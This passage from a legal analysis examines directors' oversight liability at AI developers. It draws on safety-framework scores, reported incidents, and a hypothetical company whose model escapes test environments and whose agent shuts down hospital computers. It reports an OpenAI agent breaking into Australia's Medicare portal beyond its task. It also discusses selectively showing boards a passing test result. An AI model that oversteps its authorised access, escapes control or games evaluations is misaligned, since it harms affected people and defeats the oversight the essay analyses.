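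Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On board-level oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee.

| What Stelling and colleagues scored | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
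|---|---|---|---|
| Board-level oversight of risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |

The study measured what companies had written down, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not match what the companies do, so the first row isn't a ranking of legal risk. A Delaware judge would care mostly about the board's minutes. A board could lose if it never followed its policy, however good, and one with no published policy could win by showing that it discussed failed tests every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% for how they report risk to senior management and the board, and such reporting is closer to what *Marchand* requires than the existence of a committee.

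The audit scores are more worrying for directors. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit, but for reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Directors without an independent source have to rely on management's account of how the tests went.

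### What has changed since the study

Stelling and colleagues note that, while they were writing, Anthropic released a third version of its policy that dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change. Under SB 53, the change also means that directors who decide not to pause when a competitor would not no longer risk breaking that promise.

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to make several changes. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it had not updated since April 2025. Its forthcoming model, Astra, was approaching a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, and the framework had set no safeguards for a model that capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. An expense of that size gives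 directors an occasion to ask what the monitoring has found.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a new process in September for staff to report safety problems internally. In November the company began letting four outside groups, including the evaluator METR, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessments could give the committee the independent source of information it lacked when Stelling and colleagues scored the framework. The directors' legal position depends partly on whether the assessors' findings reach them in more detail than the audit results Blue Bell's board heard.

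President Trump and technology executives also agreed in September on a plan for AI companies to regulate themselves. It calls for audits and board oversight, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Trump called the plan "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It would do little to help a shareholder's lawsuit, just as the card industry's security standards did little to help Marriott's shareholders. However, directors who had publicly endorsed board oversight would find it awkward to say they saw no need for it.

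### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 shows how slowly bad news can travel. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data.

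Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

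The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

It is not publicly known when OpenAI's board or its Safety and Security Committee learned of the breach. OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to find it, and even with a reporting rule, staff could not have told directors about a breach that nobody in the company had noticed. The directors could still have asked how much of the agents' activity anyone was monitoring.

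The next 29 days are harder to excuse because the security team knew by then. The committee was also due to oversee the Hugging Face investigation, so it had an obvious reason to ask whether agents had broken into anything else. If management told the committee in August, a shareholder would want to know why the directors let another month pass before the company warned Australia. Otherwise, the committee was missing important facts about the subject it was investigating.

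The breach would be a weak basis for a lawsuit by itself, because OpenAI has not reported a large loss from it, and SB 53 may not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. It matters more as a warning. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two further incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months. If there were another break-in by agents, the earlier ones that OpenAI was slow to detect would probably be similar enough to count as warnings under Zurn's Boeing ruling.

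The directors would answer that the company responded with new monitoring, a new reporting process and outside assessors. Judges have usually accepted that kind of answer, at least the first time. A shareholder would need the board's minutes to test it, because AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

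### Three boards at an invented company

Larkspur AI is an invented company, used here to show which facts would matter in court. It is a Delaware corporation whose only product is an AI agent. It had $2 billion in revenue in 2025, so SB 53's strictest duties apply to it. Larkspur says in its published framework that it will not release a model that escapes its test environment in more than 2 of 1,000 runs.

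In early 2026, Larkspur's staff log three failed tests of a new model. The model escapes 31 times in 1,000 runs on January 12, 19 times on February 2, and 12 times on February 23. The board meets on March 4.

Larkspur eventually releases the model. On June 7 an agent built on it escapes a customer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers, and four patients suffer serious injuries. Larkspur discovers on June 9 that its model was responsible. By then the agent has stopped and nobody is in immediate danger, so the company has 15 days, until June 24, to tell California. The incident costs it $300 million in settlements and lost contracts.

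The table gives three versions of what the board does.

| | The board hears only good news | The board orders fixes that prove inadequate | The board lets the deadline pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of March 4 | "Safety testing is going well" | Three failed tests; release postponed; $15 million for retraining and an outside test | Same as in the second version |
| Minutes of April 22 | No mention of safety | New test: 2 escapes in 1,000 runs; board approves release | Same as in the second version |
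| Release | March 15 | April 29 | April 29 |
| Minutes of June 18 | First mention of the failed tests | Board tells management to report on time | Legal advice, blacked out; a $900 million contract will close on June 30 |
| Report to California | June 22 | June 22 | July 6 |
| Likely claim | No-system | Ignored-warnings | Ignored-warnings, with a knowing violation of law |
| Closest case | *Marchand* | Boeing (2026) | Regions Bank |

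Management broke Larkspur's framework, and therefore California law, when it released a model that had failed its last test. If the board had no safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report test results, a shareholder could follow Marchand's complaint almost line by line. The positive sentence in the March minutes would hurt the directors, because it suggests that management chose to tell them only good news. The shareholder would also have a better argument about causation than Marchand did, because the framework prohibited the release. A board that knew the results would have had to stop it or knowingly break the law.

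The outcome could be the opposite if the board had assigned a committee to review every failed test and managers had hidden these three from it. The directors would then have tried to stay informed, and their case would look more like *Desimone*, in which managers deceived the audit committee and the suit failed. The managers themselves would be in legal trouble, as the chief executive and chief scientific officer were at Teligent. Since the large AI developers already have some arrangement for reporting on safety, a real case would probably depend on whether managers bypassed that arrangement or whether it never required them to report failures.

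**Inadequate fixes.** The second board would probably win. Its minutes record the warning, a response that took money and time, and a new test that met the company's limit. The shareholder would have to show that the directors knew the fix was a sham. Boeing's directors had a weaker record, because management had reported to them that retraining had not reduced the false stamping, but they still won.

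The April test result might still be weaker evidence than it looks. If the retrained model really escapes in 5 of every 1,000 runs, it would still have about a one-in-eight chance of escaping no more than twice in a test of that size. If staff repeated the test eight times, they would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one pass, and they could show the board only that one. A careful director would ask how many times they had run the test. Failing to ask is at most careless, but if the minutes showed that the directors knew about seven failures and relied on the eighth result anyway, a judge would have some reason to doubt their good faith.

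**The missed deadline.** The third board did the same things as the second until June, so it would probably defeat a claim about the release for the same reasons. Those reasons may not defeat a claim about the late report, which Larkspur filed 12 days after the deadline and six days after the contract closed.

Directors who delay a report to protect a contract are unlikely to say so in the minutes. The shareholder would have to rely on the order of events and the blacked-out passage, much as the shareholders did at Walmart. McCormick accepted a similar motive at Regions Bank, where the delay lasted about 20 months. A twelve-day delay could be enough here because the statute sets the deadline and Larkspur needed no new software to send a report. The directors' best defense would be that their lawyers honestly thought the 15-day period had not yet started, because engineers were still confirming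 that the model was responsible.

Even if the shareholder won, she could not recover the $300 million on this claim, because the late report did not injure the patients. She could seek the fine, which is at most $1 million for one violation, and any business Larkspur lost because of the delay. If the new customer canceled after learning why the report was late, that might add $40 million in lost profit. But Larkspur might never have won the contract if it had reported on time, and then it would be hard to blame the directors for that loss.
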